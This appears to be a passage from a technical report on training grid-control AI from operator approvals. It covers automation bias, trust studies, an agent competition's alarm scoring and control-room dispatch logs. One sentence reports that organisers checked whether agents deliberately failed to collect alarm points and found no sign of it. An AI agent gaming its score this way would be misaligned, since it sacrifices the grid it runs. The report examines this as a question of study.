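| Students agreed with a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with a miss | – | – | 5% |

False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a correct alert, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Students without an aid responded in 0.91 seconds. Misses did not slow the response to alerts, but they made students rely less on the aid's silence. These students watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but they did worse on their joystick task.

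False alarms also reduced reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the joystick task even in trials where the aid was correctly silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole aid as unreliable. If a controller often makes poor proposals, operators could similarly lose trust in its good ones.

The type of aid also affected how often people answered wrongly. Combining the agreement rates with the number of trials of each type gives an error rate of about 6% with the perfect aid, 11% with the aid that missed failures, and 18% with the aid that gave false alarms. The students were similar and did the same task, but a learner trained on their answers would have received about three times as many wrong labels from the false-alarm group as from the perfect-aid group.

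The exact numbers won't carry over to a control room, where operators have years of practice and faults are far rarer than one trial in two. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also wouldn't stay in use there for long. But the accuracy of operators' responses probably still depends on the errors they have learned to expect from the tool.

### Over-reliance among trained staff

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. It can lead people to carry out a bad recommendation, or to overlook a problem because no alarm went off. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of undesired outcomes. The word "apparent" matters because an operator who misses one of the five silent faults in the earlier example looks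 complacent afterwards, even though checking all 9,410 silent intervals would have left no time for anything else.

A related worry is that the more work automation does, the less able people are to cope when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their earlier meta-analysis covered 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is low for a tool that only sorts information, higher for one that recommends an action, and higher still for one that carries out the action.

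With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they were less aware of what was going on and performed worse after it failed. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance when people had to take over. The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, which is what a preference-trained controller would do.

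Few of these studies involved real operators in complex workplaces, and the one direct test with licensed crews gave a different result. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had nuclear crews follow realistic procedures in a full simulator of their kind of plant. The crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, and the predicted harm to their handling of failures did not appear.

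Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in the simulated plant, where a valve did not close, rather than in the computerised procedure system that assisted the crews. That system kept working and could well have helped the crews deal with the stuck valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. It measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what their current values were. The crews' own ratings did show more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

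The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters here because the dangerous case with a preference-trained controller is a bad action proposed by the controller itself. The nuclear experiment included nothing equivalent. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still a good reason not to assume that effects found in students will be as large in trained crews. The crews' ratings are weak evidence of over-reliance, because people can misjudge their own attention.

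### A recommendation tool in a realistic control room

In the experiment closest to grid operation, the participant distrusted the system. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested ACAT, a neural network that recommends how to prepare a grid for the loss of a component. This pilot had a single participant, a research engineer, so its results describe one person's reactions to an early prototype.

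The participant solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid. After each attempt, he used a five-point scale to rate his trust in ACAT or, if he had worked without it, in the ordinary operating procedures. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports that in five of the scenarios, his average trust was 1.7 to 2.3 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. His ratings of ACAT's reliability and competence started at about the same level as those for the procedures, then fell within the first few trials.

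One of his reasons was that ACAT identified substations by number, but operators know them by name. It also often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. He took longer to interpret a recommendation than to work out a solution himself.

In one scenario, however, the tool seems to have helped. He removed all violations with and without ACAT, but needed much smaller changes to the grid when he used it. The study's penalty score for his actions was 182 with ACAT, compared with 369 on his first attempt without it and 285 on a repeat. Using ACAT took him 15 minutes instead of 8, and his trust stayed low. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since he had already solved the scenario without ACAT. Still, a learner that treated his distrust as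 a judgement of the plan would have wrongly rated the plan as poor.

In another scenario, an operator used a trial simulation to find a plan that removed every violation. On the console that represented the real grid, he left out a step because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, and some violations remained. That console's log contains only the worse plan, so a logged action can differ from an operator's best judgement.

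*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) describes a later series of experiments that the laboratory ran with operations engineering staff. One score measured how far participants had to change continuous settings such as generator output. On this score, participants using the recommender did as well as or better than they did without it in 57% of scenarios, and better than the recommender alone in 83%. A utility that recorded only whether participants accepted the advice would have missed most of what they contributed, which was in how they changed the advice.

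Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires like these, and operators at the grid company TenneT have also scored their trust in an AI tool. Such scores can help engineers interpret an operator's rejection of a plan, but they do not measure whether the plan was good.

### Advice learned from people's own decisions

An air traffic study comes closer to the proposed training method. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues trained a program on air traffic controllers' decisions, then gave its advice to the same controllers. Each of the 34 participants, in Italy and Sweden, first solved 36 simulated two-aircraft conflicts without advice.

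The researchers wanted to train a separate model for every participant, but 36 solutions per person were too few for stable learning, so they worked out the advice for each person by hand from consistent patterns in that person's solutions to repeated conflicts. The pooled solutions were enough to train a group model. A third program used no preferences and optimised separation and flight path.

Four to six weeks later, the participants received advice from all three sources. The match between the advice and their own preferences affected how readily they accepted it and how highly they rated it. They responded better to the optimised advice when its target distance between aircraft was close to the one they preferred.

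Acceptance therefore depends partly on how familiar a plan looks. This could be useful, since preference feedback should capture things like an operator's preferred safety margin. But a policy trained on acceptance will also learn to imitate habits, and may reject better plans that are unfamiliar to operators. Acceptance data alone cannot distinguish useful preferences from habits. Operators may also reject familiar plans. The air traffic controllers rejected almost a quarter of their own disguised solutions, and TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* suggests that they may resist advice from any source, even a colleague.

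The shortage of data would also affect grids. A grid operator would give approvals at a faster rate than 36 per afternoon of simulation, but those approvals would cover many more kinds of situation than two aircraft on crossing paths. Group models need less data from each person, but they have the problems with pooled preferences that the theory predicts.

### An agent that has to warn its operator

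If operators cannot check every action carefully, a controller could at least alert them when they need to look. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition based on this idea. About 100 participants had to build agents, or autonomous controllers, to run a simulated grid and raise an alarm before failing.

The grid was a third of the standard 118-bus network. Each agent ran it for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, while an opponent program disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. An agent failed a week if any customers lost power. An alarm had to specify which of three areas was in danger.

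A formula represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but only about 1.5 a day in the long run. That long-run rate is far below the 12 an hour in the alarm standards, but each of the agent's alarms requires the operator to stop and study the grid.

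An agent that kept the grid running for the whole week received 100 points for alarms. One that failed without a valid alarm received −200. If it failed after a valid alarm, the score was:

Alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. Alarms in the last ten minutes did not count because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and alarms more than an hour ahead did not count either. Under this formula, an alarm 45 minutes before the failure scores 60 if it names the right area and 40 if it names the wrong one. The published results fit a more lenient version in which the fraction is squared, so the alarm naming the wrong area would score 56.

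The final score weighted alarms at 30% and the cost of operating the grid at 70%. Including the operating cost was essential, because an agent that failed exactly 35 minutes after a correct alarm got the same alarm score as one that did not fail at all. Marot and colleagues looked for agents that failed on purpose to collect these points and found no sign of it.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
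| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures preceded by a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it could not find a sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more quickly and used up its budget more often. In all three of the winner's unannounced failures, its last alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse. Failures like these often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which was hard for the agents to predict.

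The alarms were less useful than they appear in the table. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day while it survived, so it must have raised roughly 80, but it gave a valid warning of only five failures. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then resolved, but they would still have interrupted an operator's other work. The individual scores also imply that eight of the two agents' nine valid warnings named the wrong area, which is no better than guessing among the three areas. Marot and colleagues attribute the good timing in two of the weeks partly to luck, since the agents had run out of budget and could not raise another alarm.

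Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents, a passive one that did nothing and an active one that used simulation to look for good actions. Both failed in all 24 month-long tests. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded warned successfully in 14 tests for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. Adding a simulation of possible line losses raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The active agent was harder to warn about because it fixed the obvious problems itself and failed for more complicated reasons. Preference training might likewise produce a better controller whose failures are rarer but harder to warn about.

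No people took part in the competition. In the formula, a false alarm takes as much of the operator's attention as a correct one, and neither affects how the operator responds to the next alarm. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment behaved quite differently. The competition shows that engineers can build agents that ration their warnings, but an experiment with operators would be needed to show whether the warnings help.

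### When clicks become training labels

Overload, habit and distrust do the most damage when a company stores operators' responses and retrains on them. Suppose operators who check carefully would approve a plan only 30% of the time when the grid is under stress. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to approval against rejection, gives the plan a score of −0.85 relative to rejecting it. But stress also brings an alarm flood, and in half the cases operators approve the plan without checking. The log then shows approval in 65% of cases, and the fitted score becomes +0.62. The learner therefore scores the plan above rejection, even though operators would mostly reject it if they had time to check it.

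Distrust lowers the score instead, and more data will not correct either error. If careful operators would approve a good plan 80% of the time, but reject 40% of all proposals unread because the tool has annoyed them, the approval rate drops to 48%. The score falls from 1.39 to −0.08, so training will slightly favor dropping the plan.

An obvious remedy is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the advice, so that the advice cannot influence it. Westin and colleagues collected their training data this way, weeks before anyone saw a recommendation. They did not compare the result with a model trained on approvals, and none of the other experiments described here tested the order of judgement and advice, so the case for the remedy rests on that reasoning.

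It would also take time. The engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory needed five to ten minutes to solve each scenario without advice on his first attempt, which is too long for every decision on a shift. A utility could ask for independent judgements on only a small random sample of proposals, or collect them all in a simulator. The most informative format would probably show the controller's plan next to an alternative without saying which is which. An operator might prefer a plan they hadn't thought of, and a test that only asks for their own solution would count that as disagreement.

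Explanations are another popular remedy, but Westin and colleagues consider the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about their benefits. The ACAT pilot study suggests that better recommendations and familiar substation names would have increased trust more than more detail about how the network reached its answers.

Engineers could also record the alarm rate, the time of day and the decision time with each click. Discarding all clicks made during alarm floods would remove the stressed states where the controller most needs guidance. Replaying those situations for operators in a simulator the following week, with time to think and no alarms, would keep the states and replace the hurried answers.

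To measure how often operators approve plans without checking them, a company could run a simulator session that includes a few plans already shown by calculation to be unsafe. If operators approve 20% of these, the company knows that its other approvals are unreliable too. It can then compare shifts, displays and alarm rates to see what lowers that percentage. The test has to stay in the simulator because an approved plan on the live grid would take effect.

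## Control-room records: what operators' dispatch choices show

Control rooms record the choices operators make on a live grid during every shift. At PJM, which runs the power system in all or part of 13 US states, dispatchers approved 9,416 computed plans in one month, many more judgements than the simulator studies collected. Grid companies keep these logs for payments, audits and efficiency reviews, so any conclusion about training a controller on them is an inference. The main difficulty is that logs usually record what operators chose but not why. Analysts in Great Britain have looked for the reasons, and the strongest they found were contracts, the grouping of units in the control room, and how the statistic itself was calculated.

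### Three buttons at PJM

Every five minutes, PJM's dispatch program automatically searches for the cheapest set of generator outputs that will meet forecast demand about ten minutes ahead, with enough reserves and without overloading lines. According to PJM's market manual (2025), each run produces several solutions because the dispatcher enters several adjustments to the demand forecast. PJM's draft manual revision (2026), due to take effect on 1 December, still has dispatchers "select the best solution".

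PJM's *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020), a set of training slides, describes the choice in more detail. The dispatcher presses a minus, zero or plus button. The approved case should keep the area control error within its limits, taking into account any lines that are close to their own limits. The adjustment, which PJM calls bias, is measured in megawatts and applies to the whole region. Under normal conditions it should stay within about 1,000 MW either way, roughly 1% of PJM's average demand in 2025.

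The slides also give the approvals for May 2020. They number the cases without naming them, but the averages suggest which is which:

| Case | Share of approvals | Approvals | Average adjustment (MW) | Lowest (MW) | Highest (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 51% | 4,831 | −186 | −2,500 | +1,500 |
| Minus | 26% | 2,439 | −691 | −2,600 | +1,200 |
| Plus | 23% | 2,146 | +325 | −1,500 | +2,000 |

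These records show little about what dispatchers prefer, even though they contain thousands of choices among the same three options. A dispatcher who presses minus probably expects demand to fall short of the forecast, or sees generators producing more than the program instructed. This is a prediction about the next ten minutes, and on another afternoon the same person with the same aims would press plus. Fitting the preference formula to the shares would put the zero case 0.67 above the minus case and 0.80 above the plus case, but those scores would mean very little.

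The button a dispatcher chose is also a poor guide to how the forecast was adjusted. The zero case usually included an adjustment, and the minus case sometimes raised the forecast by as much as 1,200 MW. That could happen if a dispatcher expecting high demand had set the zero case at +1,500 MW and the minus case 300 MW below it. Because the dispatcher sets the three values and then chooses among them, a learner needs all three to interpret the choice.

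These records are useful because a dispatcher's choice among the three cases is mostly a prediction, which engineers can check minutes later against actual demand and the area control error. They could find out which dispatchers correct the forecast well, and in what weather, without asking anyone for an opinion. A program trained on that data would learn to forecast demand better, which is worthwhile but different from learning what operators value. The choice also reveals little about how much dispatchers mind an overload, since the same program computes all three cases under the same line limits.

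### Discretion over shortages and line limits

Some approvals do involve a trade-off. PJM calculates prices from the approved case, so approving one that shows a shortage of reserves can push prices up sharply. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, reports in its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) that at least one solved case showed a shortage in 5,496 five-minute intervals in 2025, or 5.2% of the year. More than one case did in 1,824 intervals, and PJM triggered shortage prices in only 147.

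The counts alone can't establish that dispatchers strongly prefer to avoid shortage prices. A case that assumes more demand will show a shortage sooner, and the dispatcher may have had good reason to think the demand would not appear. A fair test would take the intervals in which a dispatcher passed over a shortage case and compare that case's forecast with the demand that followed. At least some information about the rejected options evidently survives, since the monitor's counts include solutions that nobody approved.

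Since 2018 the monitor has recommended clear criteria for approving cases, "to minimize discretion", and gives this a high priority. PJM has adopted the recommendation in part. Its rules now cover the approval of shortage cases, but not how to choose among the cases or how much to adjust the forecast.

Monitoring Analytics also objects to another use of discretion. PJM sometimes sets a line's limit in the dispatch program below the line's actual rating, and some of these reductions are manual. Prices rose by $16.99 per megawatt-hour in 2025, and the monitor attributes most of a $2.64 portion of that rise to the reductions. They look more like a real preference than the three buttons do, because someone is paying for margin on a particular line. They might also reflect local knowledge that the rating leaves out. Without a recorded reason, a learner would apply the same margin to every similar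 line.

The monitor wants written criteria for dispatchers' decisions so that market participants can predict what PJM will do, while the designer of a preference-trained controller hopes to find judgement in those decisions that nobody has managed to write down. If PJM adopted the recommendation in full, new logs would contain less of that judgement, but engineers could program the criteria directly and would have less need to infer them.

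### How Great Britain counts passed-over units

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the British grid through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Power stations, batteries and other units submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and control-room engineers send instructions to the ones they choose. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as accepting a price when a cheaper action was available. The skip rate is the share of volume affected. If engineers buy 100 MWh of extra energy in half an hour and cheaper units could have supplied 32 MWh of it, the rate is 32%.

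Deciding what was "available" takes most of the work. Starting from the volume of all units, the method removes, in stages:

1. wind farms' offers to raise output, and trades made outside the Balancing Mechanism
2. volume that the control room could not have reached in time, or that lay behind a full line
3. actions taken for the sake of the network, such as relieving an overload
4. volume that engineers could have used only by reversing an earlier instruction
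5. units that need 31 minutes or more to start, stop or complete a minimum run.

NESO later added a sixth stage for units positioned to provide frequency response. It also publishes two rates. One is a share of all balancing actions, and the other, which people usually quote, is a share of energy actions only and excludes network actions.

That rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. In *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), Dyke also set an average target of 30% for the first half of 2026. Battery companies had complained the loudest. The average rate for batteries fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which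 stores energy by moving water uphill, fell from 59% to 49%.

A learner trained on the January 2025 log would therefore infer that engineers were much more willing to pass over a cheap unit than one trained on the December log would. The engineers' aims are unlikely to have changed that much in eleven months. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* attributes the lower skip rate to better dispatch software and a new monitor, which displays the rate in close to real time and suggests which units to instruct next to keep it low. These tools probably improved the decisions, but the later log also partly records their suggestions, so a controller trained on it would be learning in part from another program's output.

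NESO puts the cost of energy skips at only about £2.9 million a month, split almost evenly between raising and lowering output. Most skips must therefore involve either small volumes or small differences in price. A learner that treats each skip as a strong preference against the cheaper unit would badly overestimate how much extra the engineers were willing to pay to avoid it.

### Twenty-five suspected causes

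In 2026 NESO finished testing 25 hypotheses about why skips happen. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* describes the work, which compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models using over 70 variables. Analysts rated a cause as strong if, for example, it changed the skip rate by more than 2%, or affected more than 5% of the volume that engineers skipped or accepted out of price order. They rated it as weak if those figures were below 0.5% and 1% respectively. Where the measures gave different ratings, the analysts used their judgement.

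| Suspected cause | Rating | What a learner might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Units positioned to provide mandatory frequency response | Strong | Engineers like these units at any price |
| Contracts for reserve services | Strong | Engineers avoid, or favour, the contracted units |
| Division of units into zones | Strong | Engineers prefer one area or technology |
| Spare capacity kept before the peak | Moderate | Engineers distrust the units they hold back |
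| Failed communication links to units | Moderate | Engineers dislike certain owners |
| Advice from dispatch software | Moderate | The software's choices are the engineers' own |
| Decisions by individual engineers | Weak | – |
| Difficult system conditions | Weak | – |

The third column is an inference, since NESO was not studying machine learning. It shows that a logged choice can have many explanations other than the operator's preference. For example, NESO sorts units into zones such as north, south, wind, battery and pumped storage, partly to spread the workload and partly because its dispatch algorithm requires it. These zones do not match the places where the network is congested. If the southern zone needs 50 MW and its cheapest unit costs £90, an engineer may accept that unit without preferring it to a battery available in another zone at £80.

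A unit can respond to a fall in frequency only if it is running with some output to spare, so an engineer may have to buy energy from it out of price order to get it ready. The metric's early method counted this as a skip. NESO has since changed the method. It has also estimated a similar effect for pumped-storage units that are spinning in readiness, but old contracts prevent it from publishing that data. An outside company that trained a controller on the public records would therefore see the engineers' choices but not this reason for them.

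The weak rating for individual decisions is uncertain. The study found a weak relationship between skipping and engineers' total experience, and a moderate one for individuals who had worked fewer of the shifts in the data. The moderate relationship could mean that newer staff skip more or less than their colleagues. It could also be noise, because an average over a few shifts varies more than an average over many. NESO says the operator analysis has "clear limitations" and plans to make it more precise.

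The weak effect here does not contradict the large differences between experts found in simulator studies, because a skip rate is an average over thousands of mostly routine actions. Two engineers can both skip 32% of the volume while skipping different units, and habits that everyone in the room shares don't show up as differences between people. The result suggests that a utility would gain little by training only on records from the engineers with the lowest skip rates, since most of what affects the rate is outside their control.

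The combined analysis was inconclusive. NESO found relationships that were often non-linear, intermittent or contradictory, even with internal data that few outsiders will ever get. A preference learner has a harder task, because it has to explain every choice and not just an average rate.

### Skips made on purpose

Some skips come close to what preference training is meant to capture, such as those that occur when a battery is on the oversupplied side of a congested line. NESO describes how paying such a battery not to export can be the cheapest action in one half-hour but a poor one overall. The battery still holds its energy, so its owner tries to sell it in the next half-hour, and the control room has to pay again.

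Suppose a battery with half an hour of energy is due to export 20 MW onto a line that is already full. Holding the battery back for half an hour costs £200, while cutting a wind farm by 20 MW for the same time costs £300. If the congestion lasts for an hour and a half, holding the battery back throughout costs £600, but cutting the wind farm for the first half hour costs only £300 because the battery is then empty. An engineer who sees this coming chooses the wind farm, and the log records a skip because the method judges each five-minute period on its own. NESO also counts a skip when engineers hold a battery back because they may need it later in the day.

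A learning algorithm could in principle recover this knowledge from the logs. It would need to evaluate the whole sequence, since a model that scored each step separately would treat the engineer's choice as a £100 overpayment. It would also need data on how much energy the battery held, which British engineers have often lacked. A change to the grid rules required storage owners to start submitting that data by 5 November 2026, so engineers who passed over a battery in 2025 may have been unsure how much energy it held.

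NESO is now trying to turn the engineers' practice into a consistent policy. Its shortlist includes using generation before storage behind congested lines, and capping how many times a battery may cycle during each period of congestion. It consulted the industry on the options until 26 November 2026. People found a flaw in the cost calculation through the logs, and are correcting it by discussing and writing a rule that others can read and challenge. When people can put their knowledge into words, this approach seems safer than leaving it inside a reward model.

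### When workload looks like a preference

British engineers took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of more than four a minute, according to Dyke. They send so many instructions that the effort of sending each one affects which units they use.

Suppose the grid needs another 100 MW. Five batteries of 20 MW each offer it at £80 per megawatt-hour, and one 100 MW gas unit offers it at £90. The batteries are £1,000 an hour cheaper, but they need five instructions and the gas unit needs one. The engineers use the batteries in quiet periods and the gas unit in busy ones, because frequency is falling then and they don't have time to give five instructions.

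If the log contains equal numbers of quiet and busy periods, each option wins half the time, so the preference formula gives both the same reward. Since the gas unit costs £1,000 an hour more, a learner given only price and size will estimate that the engineers value having one large unit at £1,000 an hour. The controller trained on this reward can send five instructions as easily as one, but it will still pay up to £1,000 an hour extra to use one large unit, in quiet periods as well as busy ones.

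More data of this kind cannot separate the effect of unit size from the effect of the number of instructions, because for a fixed 100 MW the number of instructions is always 100 divided by the size of each unit. Recording how busy the engineers were would separate them, and so would a change in the tools that made instructions easier to send.

Britain had such a change in January 2024, when the system operator relaunched software that instructs many batteries at once. Technical problems had forced it to withdraw the first version in December. Von Henning (2024) reports figures from the data company Modo Energy in *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy after changes brought in*. Before the relaunch, control rooms used larger batteries more in proportion to their size, because they were easier to instruct in the time available. Afterwards, size and use were no longer correlated,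 and price had more influence. The total energy dispatched from batteries each week was 47% higher than eight weeks earlier.

A comparison over eight winter weeks can't rule out other causes for the 47%, such as a change in demand or in battery prices. The disappearance of the correlation with battery size is harder to explain by other causes, since weather wouldn't obviously favour small batteries. It is the best evidence in these records that an apparent preference can come from the tools operators had. The effect also lasted. By early 2025, NESO was sending batteries about 14 times as many instructions as in late 2023, for about five times the volume, so the average instruction was roughly a third of its former size.

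The extra effort of using several small units can matter even when a controller does the dispatching. Five batteries have five communication links, any of which may fail, and an operator who supervises the controller has five responses to watch. If these are the reasons for using a large unit, engineers can estimate how much each one matters and include it explicitly in the reward.

### Extra demand in California

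Operators at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) also adjust demand forecasts in the hour-ahead, 15-minute and 5-minute markets. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by its internal market monitor, they do this to correct for inaccuracies in the market's model and to make the market keep more generation ready to increase its output.

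The pattern follows the sun. Solar output collapses in the evening just as people come home, so other plants have to ramp up quickly. The largest average adjustments for any hour were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, hour-ahead and 15-minute markets | about 70 MW | about 770 MW |
| Evening, hour-ahead and 15-minute markets | about 1,800 MW | about 1,400 MW |
| Evening, 5-minute market | similar to 2025 | about 430 MW |

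The difference between the two evening rows for 2025 helps to separate the two reasons. If operators were only correcting a forecast that was too low, they would need a similar correction in both markets. Forecasts do improve closer to real time, but ordinary errors should largely cancel out over a year, whereas these adjustments tend to be upward evening after evening. Much of the nearly 1,000 MW gap is therefore probably margin that operators wanted in case the ramp went badly. Their choice of that margin shows a preference about safety, expressed on a live grid and with a price attached.

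We can't tell from the log whether the margin was the right size, because it went untested on most evenings. The monitor criticizes the practice, calling CAISO an outlier among the areas in the western real-time market for the size and frequency of its 15-minute adjustments. Most other areas make larger adjustments in the 5-minute market, closer to the event. The monitor also finds that the practice is one reason why 15-minute prices are higher than 5-minute prices.

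CAISO has been trying to reduce these adjustments, and its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) credits process improvements with reducing them and lowering costs. But the morning figure rose elevenfold in a year, so a controller trained on 2024 records would have added almost nothing at that time of day and would have looked reckless to operators in 2025. Midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more fell mainly on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was exceptionally low, and most of the extreme evening values came during a record heatwave in late May. With only two or three such episodes a year, a controller has very little data from which to learn how operators respond to unusual conditions.

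### Recording the reason

When California's grid operators dispatch a plant by hand, outside the market's solution, they already log a reason, such as voltage support or ramping capacity. In 2025, the energy from these dispatches that was priced above the market more than doubled. The most common logged reason was unit testing, and CAISO attributes the increase largely to new plants that were being tested before entering service and had not yet submitted bids. Without the logged reasons, it would look as if operators increasingly preferred expensive plants.

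Engineers can't type a reason for all 200,000 actions a month, so a control room could ask about a random 1% of them, with a short menu of reasons that includes "none of these". At 15 seconds each, 2,000 answers would take the engineers a little over eight hours a month in total. The sample should count a bulk command as one decision, even if it produces hundreds of instructions, and the prompt should wait until the engineer isn't busy. The control room could also ask about every action above a certain cost, since expensive exceptions are most likely to reveal unwritten knowledge.

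Other details need no effort from the operator, because software can save them automatically:

- **The options on screen.** At PJM this means all three cases with their adjustments, and in Britain the units that the engineer could see and reach at that moment.
- **The workload.** The number of instructions waiting and the number of engineers on shift would let a learner separate effort from preference.
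- **The advice.** A log should contain what the dispatch software recommended, so that engineers can tell an independent choice from an accepted suggestion.
- **The planning horizon.** Forecasts and batteries' stored energy, as they stood at the time, show whether an action made sense over the whole evening.

PJM says it already records every telephone conversation in its control room, and that its logging tool draws some entries automatically from other systems. The recordings may contain more of the reasons for dispatchers' decisions than any database does, since dispatchers explain themselves to power stations and neighbouring grids all day. Training on them would raise questions of consent. Operators who expect a program to learn from their calls, or a manager to compare their skip rates, may begin to speak and choose differently.

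A margin is more informative if the log also records the risk it was meant to cover. In California's day-ahead process, operators can commit extra plants after the market has closed. Slides for the CAISO report give this adjustment as a percentile of uncertainty, and operators aimed for the 97.5th percentile on only 4% of days. Unlike an instruction such as "add 1,400 MW at six in the evening", a percentile can carry over to a season with more solar panels and different forecast errors.

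## Case studies of AI tools used in control rooms

Two European grid companies have given AI tools very different amounts of authority in live control rooms. At the Dutch company TenneT, GridOptions proposes topology plans for operators to choose from. At the Swiss company Swissgrid, Optimizer Autopilot activates balancing energy without anyone approving each action. Neither company reports training its tool on operators' preferences, so any lessons for controllers trained that way are inferences.

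### How GridOptions finds its options

TenneT first applied GridOptions to a part of its 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks had changed the flow patterns. Operators check each day's plan the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for help. A strategy in GridOptions is a full schedule, with one grid topology for every time step of the day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the program generates strategies:

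1. It calculates the line flows for every permitted topology at every time step, both with all components in service and after the loss of any one of them. A linear approximation makes this fast enough.
2. It keeps topologies that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day, and makes sure that every time step has several to choose from.
3. It draws random weights for five aims: low flows now, low flows after a loss, few switching times, few split substations, and small changes from one topology to the next. For each set of weights it finds the cheapest schedules for the whole day, then draws new weights and repeats the search.
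4. It groups the schedules by the substations they switch, and from each group picks the best one for each aim and the best on average. This leaves 20 to 30.
5. The simulator that TenneT already uses in operations recalculates these with the full power-flow equations, and a dashboard displays the results.

The strategies vary because the weights are random. Suppose one strategy leaves the highest line loading at 98% without any switching, and another lowers it to 85% with four switching actions. If each percentage point of loading adds 1 to a penalty score and each switching action adds 2, the scores are 98 and 93, so the second strategy is better. If each switching action adds 5 instead, the second score rises to 105 and the first strategy is better. With enough random draws of the weights, both strategies appear on the list.

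Nobody therefore has to decide in advance how much a switching action is worth, the kind of number that made the hydropower reward so hard to write. The operator makes that judgment for one particular day by choosing a strategy, but the program doesn't learn from the choice. The first version uses only calculation and search, with no trained policy, and its developers mention machine learning as a possible way to speed it up later.

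The first version TenneT deployed was simpler still. It gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies and recalculated only the flows each day, because calculating new strategies daily took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar one before they dared to use it. The developers planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing new candidates with the operators. Their feedback thus helps decide which strategies are listed, and they can explain their objections during the review. The risk is that good but unfamiliar strategies never get onto the list.

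Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and that the proposals were significantly better than those operators often consider. The developers left a comparison over many congested days for a later article, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

### What the 2025 evaluation tested

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time in the control room. Each operator answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. Three later took part in a less structured session and rated the tool's usability and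 workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Testing every user is a strength, because the results for trust and task success can't be due to a lucky sample. The other two scores are much weaker evidence. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three operators for their excellent task results, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The usability score therefore mostly reflects people who had already mastered the tool. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ in a more stressful situation.

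The trust score of 69 is also hard to interpret. The questionnaire asked about confidence in AI support tools in general as well as willingness to use one daily, so the score partly reflects an attitude the operators already had. They had little familiarity with AI, were neutral about relying on it, and thought it could help their work.

The most important gap is that no test included poor advice, so an operator who trusted every option would score as well as one who checked them all. The developers argue that showing evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but the evaluation could not measure over-reliance. The recordings hint at why this matters, because operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions when they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the shortlist is fixed, and a test with one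 wrong entry would show whether it is safe.

### An overload missing from the forecast

GridOptions calculates every strategy from the same forecast, so a list of 20 different strategies gives no protection against an error in that forecast.

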